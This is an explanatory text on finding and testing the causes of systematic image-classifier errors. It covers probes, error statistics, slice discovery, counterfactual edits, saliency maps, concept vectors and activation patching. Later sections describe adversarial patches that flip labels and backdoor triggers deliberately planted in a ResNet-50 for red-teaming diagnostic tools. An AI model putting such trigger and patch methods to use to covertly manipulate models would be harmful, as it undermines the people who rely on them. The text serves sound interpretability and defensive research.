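Even a successful recovery shows only that tabby is the nearest other label in the direction the defender follows. If a network gives an attacked picture logits of 5.0 for tench, 4.9 for tabby and 3 for dog, lowering the tench logit slightly produces "tabby", whose score was clearly still high. If the logits are 9 for tench, 2 for tabby and 2.5 for dog, the second attack may well produce "dog". A hidden layer could still contain enough information to identify the tabby, but a probe would be needed to extract that information.

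### Information that a model never uses

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose the toy model had a fourth cue, stripes, with a weight of 0 for both classes. A probe could use stripes to pick out tabbies perfectly, yet removing the cue would not change any of the model's answers. The probe learns its own weights, so it can use values that the network's last layer doesn't use.

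In a control experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a 7 or 9 in the bottom half, where the bottom digit was the correct class. When the top digit always matched the class in training, a network that started from random weights relied on the top digit alone. It misclassified every picture in its worst group, but after they retrained its last layer, it could identify the bottom digit with high accuracy.

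Without a baseline, a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret, and it doesn't establish that the network had learned the bottom digit and ignored it. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the top digits, a new last layer could still tell 7 from 9 in the bottom half with 92.5% accuracy, even though the network had never had any reason to learn about 7s and 9s. Features learned for one pair of digits evidently respond to strokes in general, so a new classifier can use them to tell other digits apart. When the bottom half showed a car or a truck instead, the same control reached only 61.4%, not far above the 50% from guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that their networks did learn more than this control explains.

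A probe can also learn a different feature from the one it is meant to detect. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect whether a picture had an added word, and it separated the two sets perfectly. But it classified many ordinary pictures with real writing as free of text, because it had learned superficial signs of how the team had added the words.

In addition to the probe evidence, Hufe and colleagues varied how much information the text-reading heads took from the patches, while leaving the picture unchanged. The more information the heads took, the more likely the printed word was to become the label. This shows that the model uses that information when it chooses a label. Causal tests on hidden layers apply the same principle to other kinds of error.

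A failed probe also doesn't prove that a layer lacks the class information. Suppose a layer has two values, which are 0 and 1 in either order for cats, and both 0 or both 1 for fish. Together, the two values identify the animal with certainty, but no weighted sum of them separates cats from fish, so a linear probe would fail. The network's next nonlinear step could still easily compute the class from them.

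## Finding which errors are systematic

Someone who can only give a classifier pictures and read its labels can still learn a good deal about why it labels cats as fish. They can count the errors to see whether this mistake happens more often than chance would explain, and edit the pictures to see what triggers it.

### Counting cats called fish

Suppose a classifier labels 12 of 200 test cats as fish, which is 6%. A different 200 cats would give a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, has the two end points

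(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of pictures, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. With no errors among 50 pictures, it would still reach 7.1%. A network that labels none of ImageNet's 50 validation tabbies as tench might therefore still make that mistake 6% of the time on other photographs. The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent. Twelve frames from one video of one cat are closer to one error than to twelve.

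It helps to compare an error with its reverse. Suppose the classifier labels 12 cats as fish, but only 2 of 200 fish as cats. If both errors were equally likely, the 14 mistakes would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, only about 1% of the time. Blurred photographs would tend to cause mistakes in both directions, so the lopsided count suggests that something biases the classifier towards fish.

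The cause may have nothing to do with cats. If the classifier also labels 9 of 200 dogs as fish, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 cats to 9 dogs about two thirds of the time. The counts would then give no reason to think that cats are more prone to this error than dogs, and a search for the cause should include the dogs.

### False alarms among 999,000 pairs

These calculations assume that someone chose cats and fish before seeing the counts. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs of a true class and a wrong one. Even if every pair had the same error rate, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50,000 of them.

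The small number of pictures per class makes this worse. Suppose a network mislabels 10 of the 50 validation pictures in every class and picks each wrong label at random. The true error rate for every pair is then 0.02%. About 45 pairs will still have two or more errors by chance, so their measured error rates will be at least 4%, or 200 times the true rate.

A Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which here leaves 5 in 100 million for each pair. A pair would then need four errors out of 50 to count as systematic. That removes the false alarms but also misses most of the real systematic errors, because a pair with a true error rate of 4% would reach four errors only 14% of the time. Using the scan to pick a few suspicious pairs and then testing those pairs on new pictures usually works better. The old pictures can't confirm the suspicion, because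 the pairs were chosen for their high error counts on those pictures.

### Grouping the failures automatically

If the error holds up, the next step is to find what the misclassified pictures have in common. Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar pictures with a high error rate. They start from an embedding, which turns each picture into a vector so that similar pictures get similar vectors.

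d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the values in the network's last hidden layer and search for the region where the average loss is highest. A picture at distance d from the region's centre gets the weight

max(1 − τd², 0)

where τ sets how narrow the region is. With τ at 0.25, pictures at distances 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 1, 0.75 and 0. The search starts with a region that covers all the pictures, then moves and shrinks it over 5,000 gradient steps to raise the weighted average loss. For image models, the weights must add up to at least 2% of the number of pictures, because otherwise the region could close in on the single worst picture. To find a second group, the method lowers the losses of the pictures it has already covered and searches again.

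On ImageNet, the regions contained images of people at work, tools, dogs, and green plants that often had an animal hidden among them. By contrast, the images with the highest individual losses had little in common. One showed a squirrel holding a piece of pizza, and its correct label was "pizza". These results are encouraging, but d'Eon and colleagues judged most of them by eye.

Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes its vectors from CLIP, so it needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas Spotlight needs access to a hidden layer. Domino assumes that every picture belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with a typical vector, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. It adjusts the groups to fit the data as well as possible. One group might contain cats beside water that the classifier labelled "fish". A setting controls how much weight the labels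 get relative to the vectors. Too little weight produces groups of similar pictures with few errors, while too much produces groups of similar errors on unrelated pictures.

Domino then describes each group in words. It averages the group's vectors, subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose CLIP vector best matches the remainder. Subtracting the average "cat" vector makes the description more likely to be "pond" than "kitten".

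Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known failing group, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the correct name for the group first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the failure.

When the failure came from a correlation, such as fish usually appearing with water, sorting the photographs into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's clustering. So the pictures of cats labelled "fish" are already a good group to start from.

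Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they take pictures that the network didn't train on and fit a flat boundary in CLIP's space between those it labelled correctly and those it got wrong. The direction at right angles to this boundary runs from easy pictures to hard ones. To put it into words, they start with a plain caption r, such as "a photo of a cat", and compare it with more detailed captions c by computing

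(c − r) / ‖c − r‖

This isolates what the extra detail adds. The caption whose result points furthest towards the hard side becomes the description of the failure.

For a weak CIFAR-10 network, the method identified white cats on grass as hard and brown cats as easy. For ImageNet's tench, the direction depended on whether a person was holding the fish, which fits BagNet's reliance on fingers. Jain and colleagues also tested the method on known failures. In one test, a network learned to judge people's ages from training pictures that included few older women and few young men. These groups made up 33% of the data but 89% of the pictures the method flagged. In another test, they made one class scarce in each of 20 families of CIFAR-100 classes, and the top caption named the scarce class 80% of the time. This task is easier than Domino's because each family has only five classes, so guessing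 would be right 20% of the time.

The boundary separates right labels from wrong ones, so cats called dogs and cats called fish fall on the same side. Someone studying the fish errors should fit it only to cats labelled "fish" or "cat". But twelve failures are too few for this. CLIP's vectors have 512 or more entries, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can split 200 pictures into almost any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. Only its accuracy on pictures left out of the fit shows whether it has found a pattern. Jain and colleagues use that accuracy to measure how consistent the errors are.

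### How often the groups mislead

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted failures in networks by mislabelling training pictures. In the simpler experiment, networks learned to detect squares in drawings but failed on certain combinations, such as a square with a circle. In the other, networks trained on photographs failed on, for example, elephants with people. The table shows the average share of planted failures that each method found. PlaneSpot, the team's own method, reduces the network's features to two dimensions before clustering them.

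| Method | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because the groups had to cover at least 80% of a planted failure on drawings but only 50% on photographs. All the methods did worse when a network had several failures, partly because they merged two failures into one group. On the drawings, between 2% and 9% of the groups from these three methods matched no planted failure. Nobody can compute that figure for the photographs, because a network trained on them will also have unplanted failures.

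A group of errors can also make a failure seem more common than it is. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as though the network always fails on such scenes.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such groups mislead people. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs and described where they thought a network was failing. The team then found other photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that type of object. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random collections of errors. Only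 Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant. The team included the makers of PlaneSpot, which makes its low score more believable.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods. All three students who saw a group gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. A description such as "white cats on grass" is therefore a hypothesis to test on new photographs, including ones the network labels correctly.

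### Changing the suspected cause

A description of the errors can be correct without identifying their cause. Cats on grass may be farther from the camera than cats indoors, so their smaller size in the image, rather than the grass, could cause the errors. An experimenter can test this by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. For example, if a cat pictured with water is labeled "fish" and removing the water changes the label to "cat", the water was necessary for the error in that picture. If the label stays "fish" when only the cat is removed, the rest of the scene is enough to produce that label.

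Swapping backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues did, leaves traces of the editing. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by rendering the whole scene from three-dimensional models. The user supplies objects and surroundings and lists what may vary, such as pose, background, zoom or surface texture. The software renders many combinations, runs the classifier on each and records which ones are misclassified.

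One experiment tested a ResNet-18 on a coffee mug placed in 408 surroundings. The network did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. If it had used the setting as a cue, it should have done best indoors, where mugs usually are. The worst backgrounds had more edges, so clutter probably made the mug harder to recognise. Lower accuracy on one kind of background therefore need not come from a learned association.

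A second experiment did find an association between the mug's contents and the network's label. The network did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, and Leclerc and colleagues suspected that it relied on seeing coffee there, as in many ImageNet photographs. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The label stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of viewpoints, and the network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

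To test whether failures on rendered images also happen in reality, the team recreated five successes and five failures for each object in a studio and photographed them. The network's success or failure on the photograph matched the rendering 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, some rendered objects represent the real ones poorly. The network recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time, even on a plain white background.

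Image generators make such tests easier to set up. Jain and colleagues generated 100 pictures per class along their easy and hard directions, and the network did worse on the hard ones. But a white cat on grass differs from a brown cat indoors in both colour and place, so the comparison doesn't show which matters.

### A two-by-two test for water

An experimenter can test whether water makes a network call cats fish by showing it 200 cats and 200 fish, each on both a dry background and a watery one. The invented percentages below are the shares of pictures the network labels "fish".

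| Cat, dry | Cat, water | Fish, dry | Fish, water | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 80% | 98% | Water counts as evidence for fish |
| 20% | 20% | 98% | 98% | The error has a cause other than water |
| 1% | 15% | 98% | 84% | Water scenes make both animals harder to recognise |
| 1% | 30% | 98% | 98% | Water affects cats, but its effect on fish is unclear |

The pictures of fish distinguish the first explanation from the third, because a cue for fish should help the network label fish correctly, while clutter or clumsy editing should make it less accurate on both animals.

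In the last row, nearly all the fish already have the right label, so water can't raise the share much further. The logits, if available, can show whether water affects cats and fish differently. In the earlier toy model, the fish logit minus the cat logit rises from −2 to 1 when a cat moves to the water, and from 3 to 6 when a fish does. Water adds 3 in both cases, although the label changes only for the cat. If it added 3 for cats and nothing for fish, the water would be having an effect specific to cats, such as hiding their legs.

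Each cat appears in both settings, so the experimenter can count how often the label changes. If replacing the dry ground with water changes the label from cat to fish for 24 cats and from fish to cat for 2, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in about 1 in 100,000 experiments.

The experimenter has to paste in the dry backgrounds as well as the watery ones, so that both sets have the same traces of editing. The experimenter should also use more than one pond, because a single pond might contain something else that suggests fish, and should match the two kinds of background for clutter, given the mug experiment. If an image generator does the editing, someone should check that it hasn't also changed the cat.

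### Language models that propose and test causes

A two-by-two test requires someone to choose a feature to test, and people may not think of the right one. Several recent systems ask a language model for candidates. *SpurLens* uses GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, then uses an object detector to score every picture for each of them. It estimates the effect of each thing as the difference in the tested model's accuracy between the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures. Because those are different photographs, other differences between them could be responsible.

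*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) uses generated pictures to test whether an error is systematic. It starts from questions that vision-language models answered wrongly. For each suspected cue, a language model describes scenes with and without it, an image generator draws them, and people check that the pictures match the descriptions. If the cue caused the error, the tested model should do better on the scenes without it.

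*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a language-model agent to run the whole investigation. The agent proposes a cue the classifier may rely on, generates or edits pictures to test it, reads the classifier's scores and revises the hypothesis. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, the system generates new pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the scores don't differ enough, the agent starts another round, up to a limit of ten.

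The agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a detector for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Li and colleagues also built 130 test models that each depended on a known cue, and the agent's conclusions predicted their behaviour better after more rounds. But another language model rated the agent's descriptions better than those of simpler methods only about 60% of the time. The test models were artificially simple, since each combined an object detector with a rule that lowered the score when the cue was missing.

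The agent had more trouble with models that used two cues. When a test model needed both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after the first. Each figure comes from just five models. A network that calls cats fish because of either water or a hand holding the animal would be a case of the second kind, which is harder, and removing only the water would leave some of the errors in place. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, so a newer one might do better.

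*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night". A second, image-reading model scores how well each object fits the condition, and the system keeps conditions for which errors become more common as the score rises. On a benchmark of failures defined by experts, an average of 73% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The team replaced the detectors' other errors with correct answers in this benchmark, so real data would contain more unrelated errors.

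This method can also produce false alarms. To decide whether errors rise with the score, the system slides a window along the ranked objects and keeps the steepest slope it finds. With so many slopes to choose from, the steepest can be large by chance, especially since a window may contain as few as five objects. A language model can also generate hundreds of conditions in a few minutes, which makes a final test on new pictures more important.

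*UNMASK* (2026) makes part of this process more exact, but for text classifiers. A language model proposes superficial patterns and writes code for each that returns true or false for any text, so the later counts don't depend on a language model's opinion of whether the pattern is present. A separate model edits texts to test the pattern's effect. Code can check exactly whether a text contains a given word, but checking an image for "water behind the animal" would need another image model, which could make mistakes.

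## Finding the cause inside the model

Experiments on a classifier's inputs can show that water in an image makes the classifier label a cat as a fish, but they can't show which part of the network uses water as evidence for fish. Someone who has the weights can look for that part, then change it and see whether the label changes too.

### Heat maps of one logit and of the margin

A heat map, or saliency map, assigns each part of a picture a number for how much it contributes to a score. The simplest one is the gradient of the fish logit with respect to the pixels, which can miss evidence that has already had its full effect. Suppose the fish logit rises one-for-one with an input value from 0 to 1 and then stays level. If the value is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input has added 1 to the logit.

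A method called integrated gradients avoids this. It starts from a baseline b, often a black picture, and averages the slope of the score along the straight path from b to the picture x:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average slope for input i between b and x)

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions add up to the difference in score between the picture and the baseline. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a black cat always get an attribution of zero, so the choice of baseline matters.

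Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose values form a coarse grid, often 7 by 7. For each feature k it averages the slope of the fish logit over the grid, which gives a weight αₖ. The map at each position is

max(0, Σ αₖ · value of feature k at that position)

When Grad-CAM uses a 7 by 7 grid on a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so it can highlight a pond but can't isolate one ripple.

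Both methods usually analyze only the fish logit, which is the wrong quantity for explaining why the network chose fish over cat. The invented numbers below show how much each cue adds to each logit.

| Cue | Cat logit | Fish logit | Margin (cat minus fish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fur | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Water | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | −1 |

A map of the fish logit would highlight the eyes most strongly, even though they support both classes equally and so don't affect the choice. A map of the margin, the difference between the two logits, leaves out the eyes and highlights the water. It can be made by computing the gradients of the margin instead of the logit. Grad-CAM also needs the step that sets negative values to zero removed, because those values now mark the evidence for fish.

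### Maps that hardly depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed maps for a trained Inception network, then randomised its weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

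The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the layers, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its sharp, convincing maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without a neural network.

The signs of the integrated gradients values became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible, however, because the method multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. Many published maps show only the size of each value. In a map of the margin, the sign separates evidence for cat from evidence for fish, so a viewer who ignores it could mistake a meaningless map for a good one.

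In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise more than 95% of a set of shuffled labels. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticise these tests for using pictures with one centred object. Even a random network may respond to that object, which is also the right thing to highlight, so similar maps from trained and random networks don't prove that the method ignores the weights. They joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on a task in which only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant half for the trained network and both halves for a random one. They conclude that the test is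 too weak to guide the choice between methods.

Gradient noise alone can also change a map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), researchers ran the weight test on a newer vision transformer and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomizing the weights. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses, but the test doesn't show that, because a map that changes with the weights can still highlight regions the model doesn't use.

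### Cues that nobody thought to look for

In practice, the person reading the map often doesn't know which cue to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm which networks relied on the cue, they then added it to other pictures. This changed the prediction to that class for more than 85% of the pictures in the faulty networks and fewer than 10% in the sound ones.

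When a picture contained the tag, the maps of a faulty network highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its gradient maps for hand X-rays scored 0.65 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. But the maps of a sound network that did not use the tag scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the sound network's maps were slightly closer to the ideal than the faulty network's, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A bright spot on the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods detected the blurred background, and in pictures without the cue there was nothing to highlight.

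In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. The table gives the median ratings of classifiers that relied on a planted cue, so lower is better.

| Explanation shown | People not told about possible cues | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
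| Concept vectors | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of a picture, and concept vectors measure the model's sensitivity to a property the user names in advance. Only people who knew about the cue and saw the concept results rejected the faulty classifiers. A median rating of 3 means little here because some groups gave sound classifiers the same rating.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. Even if such a measure can distinguish faulty networks from sound ones, a person looking at a few maps might not be able to.

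### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Heat maps cover one picture at a time, while *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of what a whole layer represents. The researchers ran a million ImageNet training pictures through InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, and recorded the layer's values at one random position in each picture. They arranged these million lists of values on a plane, with similar lists close together, and divided the plane into cells. For each cell, they averaged the lists and generated a picture that would produce roughly that average. The atlas has regions for fur, water, lettering and fruit, among many others.

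They also estimated how much each cell supports each class:

contribution to a class ≈ h · ∇ₕ(logit of that class)

where h is the list of values and the gradient is the slope of the logit with respect to them. To compare two classes, they plotted the difference between the two contributions, which attributes the margin to features rather than pixels.

When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the generated pictures on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. Its strongest support went to "baseball". Carter and colleagues concluded that one detector was serving two purposes, responding both to stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, a baseball should count as evidence for a shark. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".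 (Since a whale is a mammal and a shark is a fish, this error is a close relative of calling a cat a fish.)

The ball's size matters because it can change which class has the highest logit. Suppose the logits for whale, shark and baseball start at 8, 6 and 0, and a small ball adds 3 to shark and 5 to baseball. Shark then leads with 9, ahead of whale at 8 and baseball at 5. A ball with four times the effect raises shark to 18 and baseball to 20, so baseball leads.

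The atlas suggested other combinations too. The network seemed to use its steam locomotive detectors to recognise scuba divers' air tanks, which distinguish the divers from snorkelers. Noodles made the network more likely to call a frying pan a "wok", but the effect was weaker.

To measure how often such patches work, Carter and colleagues tested ten of them on 1,000 training pictures of the class each patch was meant to change. The model assigned about 2 in 5 pictures to the intended class, and about 1 in 2 when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. A patch could also succeed by covering part of the original object, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise.

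Pasting in a baseball often produces the shark label, but this doesn't prove that the ball acts through the shared detector. Something else about it, such as its white curve, could raise the shark logit by another route. A stricter test would disable the detector and paste the ball in again. Carter and colleagues also note that they tested only one network and found no such patch for many pairs of classes.

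### Searching for faulty associations automatically

Someone found the baseball by browsing an atlas, whereas Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an attack to find candidate causes in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. An ordinary adversarial patch looks like coloured noise to a person, so they changed the internal values of an image generator instead of the pixels. The generator then produced a patch that made a network classify bees as flies wherever the patch appeared in the picture. Because the generator had learned to draw objects, people could describe what its patches contained, in this case brightly coloured balls.

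This suggested that the network classifies a bee with coloured balls as a fly. The patch might also have worked through some pattern that people overlook, so the team tested the idea with an ordinary object. Pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee changed the network's answer from "bee" at 55% to "fly" at 97%. For each pasted object, the team showed the six photographs out of 50 where it had the largest effect, so these examples show that the method can work but not how often it does.

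A person still had to look at the patches and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). For cat and fish, the program would first generate patches that make the network call cats fish and keep the ten strongest. It would then record the network's features, in the last layer before the logits, for these patches and for about 265,000 natural pictures. It would select the 300 natural pictures whose features are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any for which "fish" is among the network's top ten classes. Finally, it would paste each of the 300 at random places into 50 photographs of cats and keep the ten that raise the probability of fish most.

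They ran this on a ResNet-18 for every ImageNet class, targeting the five classes the network most confused it with. Of the 50,000 natural patches the program selected, 6.9% changed the label to the target in at least half of the photographs. Patches cut from real pictures of the target class did so 10.4% of the time, so the unrelated objects came fairly close. The program chose and scored its patches on the same photographs, so the rates are probably a little high.

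Many of the results were easy to interpret. Pasting cats onto envelopes made the network answer "carton", presumably because so many people photograph cats in boxes. Pasting in black and white birds made it answer "killer whale". Other results had no clear explanation. For example, pasting pictures of African elephants onto hippopotamuses made it answer "Indian elephant".

The method did much worse on unrelated classes. When the team tried to make the model classify ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on at least half of the photographs, although the generated patches usually did. Cat and fish are also unrelated, so failing to find an everyday object that makes the model confuse one with the other would be poor evidence that none exists.

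### Can the tools find a planted fault?

Nobody has a list of all the faulty associations in a real network, so it is hard to know how many a tool misses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50, four of each kind in the table.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the example works |
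|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A clownfish makes any picture an "albatross" | 93.3% |
| Style of the whole picture | Elephant skin makes any picture "ice cream" | 100% |
| Object already in the picture | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 30.8% |

The first test of 16 heat-map methods was easy. Each method received pictures that contained a patch trigger and only had to highlight it. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently on both networks tested. Occlusion covers one part of the picture after another and records how much the score changes, so it measures the effect of a real change instead of relying on gradients. It works less well for cues that are very small, very large or spread over several places, and a pond behind a cat could well be too large.

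The harder task was to discover the triggers without any pictures that contained them. Nine methods generated or searched for images that drive the network towards the target class, and 1,000 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own group of 100 people. The feature-level attacks and SNAFUE were among the best, but people using any one method picked the right trigger no more than half of the time on average. Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers from any of the images. Generating images for individual units inside the network worked less well than generating them for the target class, probably because most features involve many units.

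Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues warn that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, so naturally learned faults may be harder to find.

### Finding the direction for water

A concept vector represents a property as a direction in a layer's values. To get one for water, an experimenter collects pictures with and without water, records the layer's values for each, and trains a linear probe to separate the two sets. The vector v points at right angles to the probe's boundary, towards the pictures with water. On a picture of a cat that the network calls a fish, the quantity of interest is

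v · ∇ₕ(fish logit − cat logit)

If the slope of the fish logit in the "water" direction is positive, a small step in that direction raises the logit. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures the share of pictures for which a class logit has a positive slope in a concept's direction. An experimenter should repeat the calculation with vectors trained on random sets of pictures, since some of those will also give high shares.

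A concept vector can easily include features other than the one it is named for. In the earlier toy model, the slopes of fish minus cat are −2 for fur, 3 for scales and 3 for water. A clean water vector, (0, 0, 1), gives a slope of 3. If many of the water photographs also showed fish, the vector might be (0, 0.6, 0.8), which gives a slope of 4.2, including 1.8 from scales. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that concept vectors revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those cues, but not on the blurred background.

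A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a named concept. It learns a long list of directions dᵢ and describes each set of layer values h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, and aᵢ is the amount of feature i, which can't be negative. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the amounts, so most of them are zero for any one picture. For the cat beside the pond, the estimated contribution of feature i to the margin is aᵢdᵢ · ∇ₕ(cat logit − fish logit). The experimenter ranks the active features by this number and, for each of the top ones, looks at the pictures that activate it most. If a feature's pictures all show ponds and rivers, with or without fish, "water" is a reasonable name for it. The name is still a guess, and the approximation error may contain something that affects the margin.

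Researchers have recently used such features to study CLIP, for example to find the attention heads that respond to text in images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing selected features improved results on the Waterbirds dataset and on images with added words.

### Removing a feature and transplanting it

So far, the evidence about water is a correlation and an estimated slope. Ablation tests whether the feature affects the label by removing it. The experimenter runs the picture up to the chosen layer, subtracts aᵢdᵢ from h and runs the remaining layers on the result. In the toy model, removing water lowers the fish logit from 3 to 0 and leaves the cat logit at 2, so the label changes to "cat". Subtracting from h is safer than replacing h with the autoencoder's approximation, because the replacement could change the label by itself.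 Setting the feature to its average over ordinary cat pictures can be better than setting it to zero, because the later layers may rarely receive a value of zero.

Activation patching uses two pictures, ideally of the same cat on dry ground and beside water. The experimenter runs the model on both, saves its internal values, and copies one part of them from one run into the other. Copying from the dry run into the water run tests whether that part is necessary for the error on the water picture, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause the error.

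The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose the network has separate features for ripples and reflections, both present beside the pond and absent on dry ground. The table shows the labels an experimenter would get by moving only the ripples feature.

| How the later layers use the two features | Ripples removed from the water picture | Ripples added to the dry picture | Role of ripples in the error |
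|---|---|---|---|
| Only ripples count | Cat | Fish | Necessary and sufficient |
| Either one is enough | Fish | Fish | Sufficient only |
| Fish needs both | Cat | Cat | Necessary only |
| Only reflections count | Fish | Cat | Neither |

A researcher would miss the role of ripples in the second row by running only the ablation, and in the third by only adding ripples.

The margin gives a finer measure than the label. For example, the margin might be 2 for the picture on dry ground and −1 for the one beside water. If copying one feature's value from the dry picture into the water picture raises the margin to 1.4, that feature accounts for (1.4 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 80%, of the difference. The shares of several features may not add up to 100%, because their effects can overlap.

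In a vision transformer, the experimenter can copy the values at chosen positions, such as only the patches that show water. The result will depend on the layer, because self-attention mixes information between patches. By the later layers, the patches that show the cat may also carry information about the water, so copying only the water patches there might change nothing, even though the water caused the error.

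Work on CLIP's text-reading heads provides some of the clearest recent evidence of what causes misclassification inside a model. When Liu and colleagues disabled those heads, CLIP correctly labelled many of the pictures it had previously got wrong, so the heads were necessary for those errors.

Gorton and Lewis found that a PGD attack can activate many extra features at once, so an adversarial change may be harder to trace to one feature. Removing any one of them would probably not restore the "cat" label. An experimenter would have to test groups of features, or copy whole layers of activations from the run on the unaltered picture to find where the two runs diverge.

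### Rewriting the rule

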